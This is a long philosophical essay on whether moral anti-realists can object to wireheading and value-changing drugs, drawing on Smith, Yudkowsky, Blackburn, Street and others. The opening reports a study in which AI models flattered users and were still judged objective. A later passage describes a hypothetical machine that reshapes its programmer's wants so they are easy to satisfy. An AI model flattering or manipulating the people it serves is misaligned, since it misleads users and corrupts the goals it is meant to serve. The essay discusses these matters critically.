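Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chat, they were also 13 per cent more willing to consult the flattering model again. Yet according to Stanford, they called both kinds of model objective at the same rate, which makes this a case of deceiving the judge. A user who wants an outside view of her quarrel hears her own view repeated in neutral language, mistakes it for an outside view, and rates it highly. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive her.

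The experiments didn't include neutral replies for comparison, because participants tended to read those as approval too. Critical replies may therefore have caused part of the difference by making people more contrite. The study also didn't trace how the models learned to flatter, though it's plausible that, as it suggests, training for user satisfaction encourages flattery. The figures may differ for the newer models released since.

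A user receives approval from a model as well as giving it, so if she goes back to a model that flatters her, she is choosing her own source of approval. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it still shifted their view of the quarrel about as much.

### Defining "worthy of approval"

Smith's remedy is to want to be worthy of approval. A moral realist can say that a father is worthy of approval if he treats his daughter as he really ought to, but an anti-realist needs a definition of worthiness that doesn't depend on moral truth.

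She could say that conduct is worthy if people would approve of it once they knew the facts. This rules out the lie about the Sunday calls, since the friends would stop admiring the father if they knew about it. But the friends he has converted and the new ones he has found already know the facts and still approve.

She could add that the people approving must have no stake in the matter. Smith asks us to judge ourselves as an "impartial spectator" would, an imagined observer who is well informed and not involved. This requirement excludes employees who fear for their jobs, and men who approve of the father's neglect because it excuses their own. The father would also have to consider his daughter's point of view. The flattering replies in the experiments were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel, so the requirement would rule out much ordinary flattery. But if everyone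 in a town sincerely thought, with nothing to gain by it, that parents owe their grown children nothing, an informed and impartial observer from that town would still approve of the father.

The definition must therefore say whose standards the spectator applies. Smith's answer is the person's own standards, since he explains being worthy of approval as "being what he himself approves of in other men". This answer needs no moral truth. If the father admires men who keep in touch with their children, he can't become worthy of approval by changing his friends' minds or finding new friends, because he would still fall short of what he admires.

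This version blocks all three ways of cheating, but it gives approval only a small role. What counts as worthy now depends on the father's own standards, and other people's opinions only help him find out whether he meets them. Those standards could also be terrible. A warrior who admires men who bring home bloody spoils would become worthy by his own standards if he killed someone. And a drug could change what the father admires as easily as it could make him want only a cup of tea.

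### The spectator's own standards

Smith held that we judge our own conduct as we judge other people's, by looking at it from outside and asking whether we can sympathise with the motives behind it. His spectator therefore uses ordinary human sympathy, corrected for ignorance and self-interest. Both corrections are valuable, and an anti-realist can accept them, but they don't determine what an informed, impartial spectator will sympathise with. Byrnes thinks that people can come to care deeply about almost anything because others around them do. If he is right, impartial spectators from two societies could know all the same facts and still disagree about the father.

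Smith also saw that our conscience depends on the judgment of other people. When everyone condemns an innocent man, he begins to lose confidence in his own innocence. Smith's example is Jean Calas, whom the authorities in Toulouse wrongly executed for murdering his son. As Calas was about to die, a monk urged him to confess, and Calas asked whether the monk could really believe he was guilty. Smith thought the only effective comfort for someone in that position was belief in an all-seeing Judge of the world, whom nobody can deceive or corrupt.

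Defending Calas doesn't require moral truth, because he and his accusers agreed that a man must not murder his son. The accusers were wrong only about what had happened, and any judge who knew the facts would have cleared him. An anti-realist can therefore say that Calas deserved no blame, though she can't comfort him with the thought that someone actually knows it.

A judge whose standards differ from ours is a harder case, and Smith discusses one later in the same chapter. The French preacher Massillon had told a regiment that one day of its hardships, if offered to God, might have earned the officers eternal happiness, whereas ten years of army service had earned them nothing. Smith refused to believe that God values a monk's self-denial above the dangers of war, and he called the comparison "contrary to all our moral sentiments". He complained that people who think this way send to hell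 the heroes, lawgivers, poets and inventors whom everyone naturally admires.

So he trusts the perfect judge only as long as its verdicts resemble human ones. This is consistent with his belief that God gave people their moral sentiments and so is unlikely to reject them. Without that belief, the dilemma returns. If the spectator takes his standards from us, they change whenever something changes our values, and if he takes them from somewhere else, we may have to stop admiring what we now admire. An anti-realist can give the spectator her present standards or replace him with a better-informed version of herself, but she still has to explain why either should overrule the person she would be after the drug.

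## On what grounds can someone who denies moral truth object to wireheading?

An anti-realist who refuses the drug has to explain why her present standards should take priority over those of the person she would become. She could judge every future by what she values now. She could insist that some things would be wrong even if she came to approve of them, and explain that this claim expresses an attitude she already has. Or she could test each of her values against the rest. None of these replies requires a moral truth that is independent of what people value.

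### The violinist and the wall

Suppose a violinist cares only about playing well. With her talent and the years she has left, she can reach 4 out of 10 by her own standard. A surgeon offers to alter her so that she values staring at a wall instead. She could always do that, so she would reach 10 out of 10 by her new standard for the rest of her life.

| Values that set the score | She stays as she is | The surgeon alters her |
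|---|---|---|
| Whichever values she would hold in that future | 4 | 10 |
| Her present values | 4 | 0 |
| The altered values | 0 | 10 |

In the top row, the operation changes the standard along with the outcome, and by the changed standard she should accept. The middle row uses the present-values standard. The second future scores 0 because nobody plays the violin in it, so by this standard she should refuse.

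The top row compares a 4 for music with a 10 for wall-staring. Using each version of the woman's own score looks fair, but the two scores measure different things, like one pupil's mark in French and another's in woodwork. Comparing them makes sense only if what matters is how fully a person gets what she wants, whatever that is. Some people do think this matters most, but the violinist, who wants to play well, does not.

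An anti-realist can agree that music matters to her only because she values it, and still care about music without caring about the fulfilment of whatever wants a surgeon might give her. So even if our own valuing makes things valuable, it doesn't follow that rewriting our values is as good as changing the world. The sceptic relied on the top row to draw that conclusion.

Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) describes a machine whose programmer has tried to make it do what he wants. The machine scores each possible future by what he wants in that future. Each unit of a thing earns one point if he wants it weakly, two if he wants it strongly, and none if he doesn't want it. If he now wants something that is hard to get, and iron is easy to get, the machine scores highest by making him crave iron and then producing a great deal of it.

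Yudkowsky thinks no patch would fix this. If the machine ignored how strongly the programmer wanted things, it would still gain by making him want something it could almost certainly supply. If its designers forbade it to change him at all, it couldn't talk to him, since conversation changes people. If they banned particular methods, it would look for others. He points out that people don't welcome the idea that someone might make them want something easy to supply, so the machine judges futures very differently from the way they do.

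### Morality as a fixed question

Yudkowsky explains the difference with two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", the first works out what 2 + 3 is, so it can be wrong, for instance by showing 6. The second works out what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is the correct answer to that question.

In Yudkowsky's view, people resemble the first calculator. When the father asks what he ought to do, he is asking what will keep his daughter safe, how the people around him can enjoy life more, and many other things he couldn't list. He isn't asking what he will end up wanting. Yudkowsky uses "right" to name the answer to that long question. The drug would make the father ask something else, but it wouldn't change the answer to what he is asking now, just as rewiring a calculator doesn't change the sum of 2 and 3.

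Yudkowsky wrote the essay to correct a summary by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had understood him to claim that "I should do X" means I would try to do X if I were fully informed. The two readings give different answers after the operation. The altered woman could know every fact about music and walls and still try to stare at a wall, so by Ord's summary she should stare at a wall. On Yudkowsky's view, she is no longer asking the question that the violinist's "should" refers to.

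Only the starting point of the question is fixed. Yudkowsky accepts that moral arguments can change what people ultimately value, and even what they count as a moral argument, as long as these changes develop from that starting point. Distinguishing such changes from tampering requires a separate test.

The philosopher David Lewis considered a similar move in 1989, tying "value" to how people are actually disposed to feel. He thought this made the worry about contingency harder to express but did not remove it. The father might grant that "right" refers to his own question and still wonder why he should go on asking it. Yudkowsky can answer that this "should" refers to the same question, so he should. That is consistent, but someone who feels the worry will suspect that he still has it and has only lost the word he was using to state it.

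### Gandhi and the murder pill

In a well-known test case, LessWrong contributor erratio imagines Mahatma Gandhi as a perfect pacifist and offers him a pill that would make murder seem acceptable while leaving his other values alone. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want his future self to do things he can't accept now. Assuring him that he will feel no guilt afterwards wouldn't help, because guilt might have kept him from killing, and its absence makes the pill worse.

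erratio then asks what could change Gandhi's mind. Perhaps a serial killer is hiding under his bed, or he alone could stop a researcher who is about to complete a disastrous artificial intelligence. These additions show that the present-values standard isn't a rule against ever changing one's values. Suppose the pill would lead Gandhi to commit one murder but let him prevent ten. If he wants as few murders as possible, whoever commits them, he should take it. If he cares above all that he himself never kills, he should refuse. In both cases he decides by what he values now, and one of the things he may decide is to give up a value for the sake of another.

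### Judging the whole future by present values

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) applies the standard to the whole future. It argues that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that have nearly all of our values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind has all our favourite feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. Like someone in an experience machine, it feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery when it has done neither.

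Yudkowsky questions whether even such an intelligent mind would correct its values, since it would need a standard to correct them by. Judged by the values it has, replaying the best experience is the best thing it can do. The standard that condemns these futures exists only in human brains. If human values disappeared, nobody would be left who wanted them back. Likewise, the violinist will have no complaint once the surgeon has finished.

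He doesn't want the future to look like the present, and says he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. But he thinks that liking strangeness is itself a human value, and that a strange and wonderful future will come about only if someone who wants it is still able to act.

The claim that value is fragile goes further than the standard of judging by one's present values. A person could apply that standard and still find a good deal to like in a future where a billion people never got bored and contentedly reread the same novel. Yudkowsky leaves most of the argument for fragility to earlier essays. The violinist can object to wireheading without the fragility claim, since the wall has nothing she wants.

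### Where the present-values standard gives less help

The standard protects only what a person already values. If the violinist were a hedonist and the wall made her ecstatic, the operation would fully satisfy her present values. Likewise, the few people in Inglis's survey who liked the idea of pure pleasure for all humanity could apply the standard correctly and choose that.

The standard also assumes that present values are definite enough to give scores, as Goetz would point out. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about why anti-realists should bother with ethics, similarly complains that anti-realists tend to insist that a muddled human being has a consistent utility function hidden inside her, "like the tree inside a seed". A real violinist might prefer touring to teaching, teaching to recording, and recording to touring. No set of scores fits those preferences. Making them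 consistent would mean overriding one of them, which would be a loss because she really feels each one.

But he thinks we can still make some judgements despite the muddle. If Bob stabs a pencil into his own eye on a dare, we can tell he has made a mistake without ranking all his preferences. Likewise, the violinist can be torn between touring and teaching but quite sure she would rather do either than look at a wall. The standard works best when a change would destroy nearly everything a person cares about, and worst when it would trade some of her concerns for others.

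The violinist has to choose using her present values because she has no others to choose with. She isn't claiming that the present has special authority over other times. That claim would be open to question, since a woman of 40 may be glad that her 15-year-old self didn't get to decide everything. Even a student who lets a teacher reshape her taste, expecting to love music that now bores her, does so because she already wants to understand music better.

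### Blackburn's quasi-realism

The father can use the present-values standard to make his choice, but he may also want to say, more strongly, that neglecting his daughter would be wrong even if he came to approve of it. That sounds like moral realism, and a sceptic will say he isn't entitled to make that claim.

The British philosopher Simon Blackburn has argued since the 1980s that expressivists can earn the right to talk as realists do about moral truth, mistakes and knowledge. Expressivism is the view that a person who makes a moral claim expresses an attitude rather than reporting a fact. Blackburn calls his project quasi-realism.

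Blackburn interprets the father's remark as another moral judgement, whereas a sceptic interprets it as a theory about where wrongness comes from. The father imagines a future in which the drug has made him approve of neglecting his daughter, who is ill and alone. He judges that neglect by the attitudes he has now, and condemns it. His future approval is one of the facts about the situation he is judging, and it doesn't make that situation any better.

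Someone who said the neglect would be fine once he stopped minding would be expressing a different attitude, one that depends on how he feels rather than how she is. Blackburn's own example was kicking dogs. He argued that kicking a dog is wrong because of the pain to the dog, and that decent people don't let their verdict depend on how anyone feels about the kicking.

This answers the complaint that an anti-realist can object only that she herself wouldn't like the result. The father's objection comes from his attitudes, but it is about his daughter. He could already use the present-values standard to choose, and Blackburn explains why he can express that choice in ordinary moral language without appealing to an external moral truth.

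### Could the father be wrong about his deepest values?

In *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error* (2007), Andy Egan argued that quasi-realists can't make sense of one kind of self-doubt. People sometimes wonder whether their own moral views are mistaken. A realist would say they are wondering whether a view fits the moral facts. Blackburn had suggested that they are wondering whether they would give the view up if they improved by their own standards, for instance by becoming better informed or more imaginative.

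Egan then calls a view stable if its holder would keep it through every such improvement, and he calls a stable but mistaken view a fundamental error. We can easily suspect other people of fundamental error. We might think that a slave owner of 1780 would have kept his opinion of slavery through every change he regarded as an improvement, because he had terrible ideas about what counted as one.

Now suppose the slave owner asks whether his own views are mistaken. On Blackburn's suggestion, to think that one of them is mistaken is to think that he would give it up after improving. A stable view is one he wouldn't give up, so it can't be mistaken in this sense. He can therefore conclude, without examining any of his views, that none of them is fundamentally mistaken, though he can't conclude this about anyone else's. Egan found this unacceptably smug. It is also a problem by quasi-realism's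 own standards, because Blackburn wants to preserve ordinary moral thought, in which nobody has such a guarantee.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had misread him. Blackburn had explained what people are doing when they judge a view mistaken, and had never said that instability is what makes a moral view mistaken, so his theory doesn't imply that anyone's stable views are true. Sebastian Köhler (2015) answered that the objection still holds after this correction. If judging my view mistaken just is judging that I would abandon it, then I can't judge that a view I would never abandon is mistaken, whatever it is that makes views mistaken.

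Köhler seems right that the quasi-realist needs a better account of self-doubt. The father knows that other people have felt sure of bad ideas about what counts as improvement. He may reasonably suspect that his own ideas are bad too, though he can't say what better ones would be. A theory built on attitudes might be able to account for that suspicion.

Egan's objection matters less for wireheading than for quasi-realism in general. To refuse the drug, the father needs to be able to say that a value he would come to hold is mistaken, and he can say that as easily as he can about a stranger's value. But if the theory does let people dismiss the possibility that their own values are fundamentally mistaken, it will let him dismiss it just as confidently once he cares only about tea.

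### Street's constructivism

In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), the American philosopher Sharon Street holds that a person has a reason to do something when her judgement that she has that reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. A person can therefore test one of her values against the others, and it is correct for her if it withstands that scrutiny.

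The scrutiny has some force because not every combination of attitudes counts as valuing. Suppose a man claims that he has overwhelming reason to be in Rome tonight, knows that flying is the only way to get there, and sees no reason to fly. Street would say that he doesn't really value being in Rome. Carlsmith similarly points out that nobody can both give everyone equal consideration and be especially helpful to her friends. An anti-realist who says she doesn't care about consistency still can't do both, so she has to choose.

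Unlike the other two replies, Street's test implies that Gandhi is mistaken by his own standards after he takes the pill, even if he feels no doubt. The pill changes only his opinion of murder. He still loves his neighbours, wants to relieve suffering and grieves with the bereaved, and his new opinion won't survive if he examines it in light of those concerns. A patient friend could therefore show him his mistake. The present-values standard explains why he refuses the pill beforehand, and constructivism explains why he has reason to want an antidote afterwards.

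The same goes for the father, if the drug removes only his concern for his daughter. Perhaps he promised his wife before she died that he would look after the girl, and still thinks a man should keep his word. Portenoy's patient saw the conflict without a friend pointing it out, and begged her family to take away her electrode control.

If a more thorough surgeon left the violinist valuing only the wall, her love of it would pass Street's test, because she would have no other value that counted against it. Some constructivists try to avoid this result. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Immanuel Kant, argues that anyone who values anything must value her own capacity to choose ends, and so must respect that capacity in other people. If that were right, even the altered violinist would owe something to her old friends. Critics have mostly attacked the step from valuing one's own capacity to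 valuing everyone's.

Street doesn't expect any such argument to succeed. She thinks that valuing things doesn't in itself commit a person to any particular values, so what people have reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wanted only to make others suffer, would have reason to torture them. Part of her defence is that a creature that consistent would be far stranger than any human tyrant, so our feelings about real tyrants are a poor guide to it. Even so, many readers regard Caligula as a reason to reject her theory.

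Carlsmith raises a different worry about views on which the right answer is wherever a person's reflection ends. Nothing seems to constrain such reflection. It might end at "maximize bricks!", and that would then be the right answer. Street can reply that the father's values do constrain it, since he won't arrive at bricks unless something he cares about leads him there. But they may not constrain it enough to give a single result. If he examined his career in light of his family first and his ambitions second, he might end up with different values than if he had started with his ambitions.

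### The wirehead agrees with herself too

If someone offered after the operation to turn the woman back into a violinist, she would judge the offer by her new values, shown in the bottom row of the table. A life of music scores 0 and the wall scores 10, so she would refuse. She might not understand why anyone would practise scales for eight hours a day. She could add that turning away from the wall would be wrong even if she came to approve of music. If she examined each of her values in light of the others, she would find no reason to change any of them.

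She can use every argument that the violinist used. Each woman reasons perfectly well from where she starts, and no further fact shows that only the violinist used the arguments correctly. An anti-realist has to accept that this symmetry is real, because that is what it means to deny any moral truth independent of both women.

Yudkowsky invented the Pebblesorters, a species whose highest value is sorting pebbles into prime-sized heaps. In the comments on *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Morality*, a reader argued that human morality differs from the Pebblesorters' values because it approximates objective truths about well-being and cooperation, much as human counting approximates truths about numbers. The reader called morality a "Good Move" and denied that piling up pebbles was one.

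There are truths about how agents can cooperate, but they don't favour our aims, because creatures with very different aims would also benefit from learning them. The Pebblesorters could use them to organise larger teams and build more heaps. Byrnes similarly observes that companies routinely cooperate through contracts and audits without caring about one another's profits. The woman at the wall could know everything about well-being and still not care about it.

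The symmetry is real, but it would give the violinist a reason to change only if she played because her values are self-endorsing. Yudkowsky denies that anyone should reason that way. In *No License To Be Human* (2008), he writes that self-consistency in the way one makes decisions "is not that-which-is-right". He compares values with methods of learning about the world. Most people trust experience, and experience supports their trust. A gambler might believe that whatever has failed most often is the most likely to succeed next time. He can use this belief to defend itself, since it has failed so often that it must be due for a success. His method is as self-endorsing as ours, yet nobody feels a need to adopt it.

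Yudkowsky warns that the analogy isn't exact. The gambler presumably wants money and will lose it, so he and his critics share a test that his method fails. The violinist and the woman at the wall share no such test. The comparison still shows how easily a mind can endorse itself. The violinist plays because she loves the music, and she doesn't love it less when she learns that another mind is equally pleased with its own pursuits.

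Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion from the slogan that rationality is about winning. A person's values determine what counts as winning for her, so she doesn't win by exchanging them for values that are easier to satisfy. He also thinks that anti-realists reach the limit of their usual methods here, because they know how to reason about achieving a given goal but have much less to say about which goals to have. The violinist therefore has no independent proof that she should stay as she is, but the surgeon has no argument for changing her either.

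Byrnes says more bluntly that if he had been born a sadist, he would have valued causing pain. He wasn't, so he values the absence of pain, and learning how easily his values could have been different doesn't make him want to give up what he cares about most. He doesn't expect to persuade a sadist to change, but he still intends to stop sadists from getting their way.

All three say that a reason to switch would have to appeal to something the violinist already cares about, and the symmetry doesn't. The symmetry might persuade someone who wanted to be impartial between all the people she could become, and who gave the woman at the wall an equal vote, but few people want that. A more careful sceptic might say only that the violinist should be indifferent, but she would then have to judge from a position where she valued nothing, and from there she would have no reason to be indifferent either.

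### The charge of arbitrariness

Many people will still feel that something is missing. In the post that prompted Byrnes's reply, the writer nostalgebraist imagined a soldier who thinks, as he shoots at the enemy, that if he had been born in their country he would be shooting at his own comrades with equal conviction. Only his values would be different. He can't argue with the men he is shooting at, because he has no argument in his own favour. Byrnes accepts that the description is broadly accurate but denies that it refutes anything.

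Values are not arbitrary in the sense that people pick them on a whim. The violinist, for example, has practised for thirty years and can explain at length what she hears in Bach. Her values are arbitrary in the sense that no argument for them would persuade every possible mind, but she accepted that when she gave up moral realism. The sceptic needs a claim between these two, that a person who sees how easily she could have valued something else ought to be less committed to her values.

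The father has a good answer to that. If he had married someone else, he would have had a different child and loved her just as much. He has probably known this for years, and it has never tempted him to exchange the daughter he has. When he explains why he loves her, he talks about her, and what he says is true even though he became her father by chance.

The answer works less well for the soldier, because he is killing people. The father asks very little of strangers when he loves his daughter, but a person who imposes her values on others seems to owe them a reason they could accept. Anyone who wants present human values to shape the far future, as Yudkowsky does, proposes to impose them on a very large scale, and some of those affected might have preferred wireheading. She can argue from any values they share with her. If they share none, she can only oppose them or leave them alone,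 and she must use her own values to decide which.

Suppose a man has never had an operation, and after informed and careful thought he wants to spend his life looking at a wall. The violinist can play for him and tell him what he will miss. If he listens to all of it and still goes back to his wall, nothing in Yudkowsky, Blackburn or Street would let her show him that he has made a mistake.

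## How do such values differ from a moral realist's?

A moral realist can say that the man at the wall has made a mistake, even though he has thought carefully and knows all the facts. Whether she would say so depends on what she thinks the moral truth is. If she thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and the wall gives him pleasure, she will think he has chosen well and may advise the violinist to join him.

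### A realist argument for the wire

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, writing as Hewitt (2008), argued in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* that pleasure is objectively good because of how it feels. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a lemon's yellow looks. A cold drink, a good joke and news of a daughter's recovery feel different in most ways, but Hewitt holds that all pleasant experiences share one quality, and that the only accurate word for it is "goodness". Unpleasant experiences, in her view, share a felt badness.

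On Hewitt's view, people get their concepts of good and bad from feeling these qualities in experience, so the concept of good implies that an experience that feels good is good in itself. It is good whatever anyone thinks about it, so a stern monk's enjoyment of a warm bath is good even if he believes that pleasure is worthless. Other people's experiences have the same quality, so it would be arbitrary for someone to pursue it only in his own. She concludes that people ought to bring about the greatest total balance of good experience over bad, counting everyone who has experiences.

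The main objection comes from the early twentieth-century English philosopher G. E. Moore. If "good" simply named a quality of pleasure, it would be pointless to ask whether a pleasure is good, just as it is pointless to ask whether a bachelor is married. But people can sensibly ask this, for example about the pleasure of seeing a rival fail. Hewitt offers two explanations. They may be asking whether the pleasure is good all things considered, which depends on effects that nobody can discover by thinking about concepts. They may also associate the pleasure with something bad, such as the rival's misfortune, and mistake that badness for a feature of the pleasure.

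These explanations deal with gloating, but not with a man who has set effects and associations aside, agrees that his pleasure feels good, and still asks why there should be as much of this feeling as possible. He can learn what the feeling is like by attending to it, but it is hard to see how he could also learn that he ought to double it, or that he would be wrong to give some of it up to know the truth about his daughter. People who attend to their pleasures with equal care disagree about this, and they can't settle who is right by looking inward again.

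If Hewitt is right, her premises also determine when people should wirehead. The machine described earlier would raise the father's happiness from 6 to 10 and cut his daughter's from 8 to 2. By Tomasik's weights he should plug in, but Hewitt counts father and daughter equally. Their total happiness is 14 if he stays out and 12 if he plugs in, so he should stay out. But if his daughter can have an equally good machine, the total rises to 20 when both plug in, so they both should.

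The same reasoning applies to everyone. If robots could maintain machines that gave real pleasure, and nobody who could suffer remained outside, Hewitt's premises imply that all of humanity ought to plug in. A father who kept his family out would be doing wrong. Hewitt argues that in the world as it is, hedonism departs from ordinary moral opinion much less than people suppose. She could point out that nobody can yet build a safe machine, and that anyone who plugged in now would leave others in pain, but these are only reasons to wait. An anti-realist hedonist needn't conclude that everyone ought to plug in. She can plug in herself and regard other people's refusal as a difference in what they value.

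A hedonist realist could resist this by changing the theory. The philosopher Fred Feldman has explored the idea that pleasure in something true is worth more than pleasure in an illusion. This view would favour honest letters over doctored ones, but only by giving truth some weight alongside pleasure. It might still allow the button, because the button deceives nobody.

### Maximising helium

Realists who reject hedonism can condemn wireheading by arguing that love or knowledge matters regardless of how anyone feels about it. But a moral truth that doesn't depend on what people care about may also be unrelated to it. In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, Carlsmith imagines future philosophers discovering that people should produce as much helium as possible. Everyone sees that the proof is sound and understands exactly what making helium would involve, but they still have no wish to make any.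 Carlsmith compares people in this position to a sociopath who knows what is right and doesn't care. Aliens who did care about doing what is right might be horrified to see people spend their time on friendship instead of making helium.

Some people might make helium anyway, out of duty. Carlsmith suggests that they might look for things to like about it, raise their children to like it or, failing that, rewire their own brains. The rewiring would act like the father's drug but with a different object, so that a father who cared about his daughter would care about helium instead. A realist who accepted the proof would have to call this moral progress, which fits Goetz's claim that absolute values would displace human ones.

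Carlsmith thinks people can be this alienated only if what he calls externalist realism is true, meaning that someone can fully understand what she should do and still not care about it. An internalist realist holds that full understanding would make her care. On that view, if helium were the highest good, the aliens could explain it until humans saw its appeal. Carlsmith finds internalism more attractive but can't see how it would work. Knowledge usually motivates people by connecting with something they already want, as news of a fire motivates someone who wants to stay alive to leave, but the internalist needs facts that could motivate anyone, whatever she wanted before.

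An anti-realist can avoid the problem by saying that a person should do whatever she would care about if she understood everything. This implies that a machine that coherently wanted only paperclips should make them, even if it had to kill someone to do so. Carlsmith still cares more about avoiding alienation than about whether realism is true. He imagines waking in a cage in Hell, where demons tell him that his punishment is God's will and that he shouldn't try to escape. On either internalist view, he knows that if he really should stay, he would agree once he understood, but on the externalist view he might be obliged to stay and never be able to see why.

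One of his readers noticed that an anti-realist might not escape alienation either. A mathematician chooses a problem but not its answer. Similarly, the father's values might determine what question he is asking, and the answer might still appal him. For example, he values fairness, and he might conclude on reflection that he should spend most of his time on strangers' children. But unlike the dutiful helium-makers, he can weigh fairness against his love for his daughter and revise whichever he cares about less.

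Most realists would say that the moral truth couldn't be about helium. They may be right, but they need a reason to think so. If their reason is that nobody cares about helium, they are using human concerns as evidence about a truth that is independent of human concerns.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that this evidence is very weak if realism is true. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants, so it is unsurprising that people in most cultures think they have reason to stay alive, repay kindness and do more for their own children than for strangers.

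Street thinks people inherit older tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than inheriting these judgements directly. Chimpanzees share some of these tendencies, and people's judgements loosely follow them. If humans had evolved more like lions, a man might feel that killing another man's infants was called for, and their mother might not hold it against him. People's considered moral judgements would probably have been different too. Street admits that the details of her evolutionary story are speculative.

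A realist has to say how natural selection relates to the moral truth. One option is to say that the two are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. The realist may answer that people have also reflected on their values for thousands of years, which is like steering with a compass. Street replies that reflection only tests some value judgements against others. If selection distorted all of them, comparing them with each other won't remove the distortion.

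The other option is to say that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis with a rival. On the rival account, a moral judgement works somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, because it links a situation to a useful response. Parents who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the judgement was true.

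Street thinks the rival account is better in three ways. It is simpler, because it doesn't need moral truths. It is clearer, because it doesn't have to explain how noticing a moral truth with no physical effects would have helped people survive, as noticing a fire or a predator did. It also explains more, such as why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This tendency plausibly helped their ancestors reproduce, and few realists would want to say that it evolved because outsiders deserve worse treatment.

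*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) shows the limits of such an argument with the example of a woman who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. She no longer has a good reason to hold the belief, though it may still be true. Likewise, if Street's argument works, a realist has no good reason to expect human values to be close to the moral truth, but the argument doesn't show that they are far from it.

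### How realists reply

Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail, so evolution may have made people sensitive to moral facts. Others suggest that moral insight, like the capacity for astrophysics, is a by-product of some more general ability. Street thinks moral insight would be too specialised to have arisen by accident. The comparison with astrophysics is also weak because astronomers can check their theories against telescope observations, and moral philosophers have nothing similar.

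Dale and Saad mention the objection that evolutionary arguments would undermine too many other beliefs. They add that when an argument would undermine a large part of what someone believes, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than the beliefs.

A realist can also argue by cases. If survival and the welfare of children really are good, then natural selection pushed people towards the truth, although for other reasons. If they aren't good, then people are badly mistaken about morality, and a theory is no worse for implying that they are. Either way, learning about evolution changes nothing. This reply is consistent, but aliens that had evolved to love helium could use it too, and it will reassure only someone who already trusts her judgement that survival is good.

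Dale and Saad report that in 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolution discredits self-interested values but not universal benevolence. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, some moral knowledge survives. But the father's belief that he owes more to his own daughter than to a stranger may not, since natural selection would produce that kind of belief. Many people would count it among the human values they most want to keep.

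Naturalists have the best answer to the helium case. If moral facts are facts about what human beings need to live well, as Foot thought, no proof could show that people should spend their lives making helium. Street asks whether such facts depend on people's attitudes. On Peter Railton's account they do, because a person's good is roughly what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. If a woman changed so much that she would no longer want to value a long life, even with full information, a long life would stop being part of her good. Street therefore counts Railton's view as anti-realist. The view also has trouble with the drug, because if the altered father would want to want only tea, tea would be his good.

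Foot's view avoids this, because what humans need doesn't depend on what any one person wants. Street objects that people have to use their moral judgements to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and that evolution influenced those judgements too. Foot's defenders could answer that natural selection shaped both what children need and their parents' belief that they should provide it, so there is no strange coincidence to explain.

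This seems the most promising reply, because it keeps moral truth close to human life and still implies that the drug is bad. But moral truth and human values could differ even on this view. If hostility to outsiders once helped human groups as roots help an oak, Foot's defenders must explain why it isn't a virtue. And if a surgeon altered all humans so that they needed only a wall to look at, they might have to count as good by a standard based on the nature of the species.

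Hedonist realists can try to avoid the problem by appealing to pain. They may say that evolution explains why burns hurt, but that someone with a burn can feel directly that the pain is bad. Street answers with a second dilemma. If pain is a sensation that a creature might like or dislike, then a patient who enjoyed it because of a drug would still have a reason to stop it, which is hard to believe. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature dislikes it, then its badness depends on an evaluative attitude, as anti-realists say. The hedonist can reply that the dislike is a feeling and not a judgement. Hewitt defines realism as the view that some normative facts don't depend on our normative judgements. Whether her view is realist in Street's stricter sense depends on whether feeling a dislike is already a way of valuing.

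### Four fathers and four tests

Four hypothetical fathers each have a daughter abroad. The first, a signal-seeker, wants only the strongest possible reward signal in his own brain. The second, an anti-realist, wants his daughter to be well and to live a real life, cares about this more than about pleasure, and judges every option by his current values. The third, a hedonist realist, thinks pleasure is the only real good, whoever feels it. The fourth, a non-hedonist realist, thinks his daughter's real life and his love for her matter regardless of what anyone values. Above all, both realists want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

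| Father | Lifelong pleasure for him and his daughter, without a real life for either | A proof that what he most cares about is wrong | A pill that makes him want only tea | News that his altered self would approve of wireheading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-seeker | Accepts | Carries on | Takes it if his signal will be stronger | Gives it no weight |
| Anti-realist | Refuses | Carries on | Refuses | Gives it no weight |
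| Hedonist realist | Accepts | Tries to change | Takes it if there will be more pleasure in total | Treats it only as a clue to how pleasant wireheading is |
| Non-hedonist realist | Refuses | Tries to change | Refuses | Gives it no weight |

In the first test, a current gives the pleasure without any of the things that used to produce it. The signal-seeker accepts because his own signal will be strong and he doesn't mind what happens to his daughter. The hedonist realist accepts because he and his daughter will both feel wonderful. The other two refuse because the current would take away the life they want for her. A small change to the test would distinguish the two who accept. If only the father could have the current and his daughter would suffer without him, the hedonist realist would refuse, because the total would be 14 if he refused and 12 if he accepted. He would also refuse a current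 that strengthened the signal without giving any pleasure.

Readers of *Zombie existential angst?* discussed something like the second test. One reader asked the writer to imagine "valutrons", subatomic particles that make things valuable. The writer would try to produce as many as possible only if this were a shortcut to what the writer already valued. If cooking for friends yielded few valutrons and stabbing everyone yielded many, the writer would still prefer to cook. The anti-realist father would respond the same way to a proof that he shouldn't care about his daughter.

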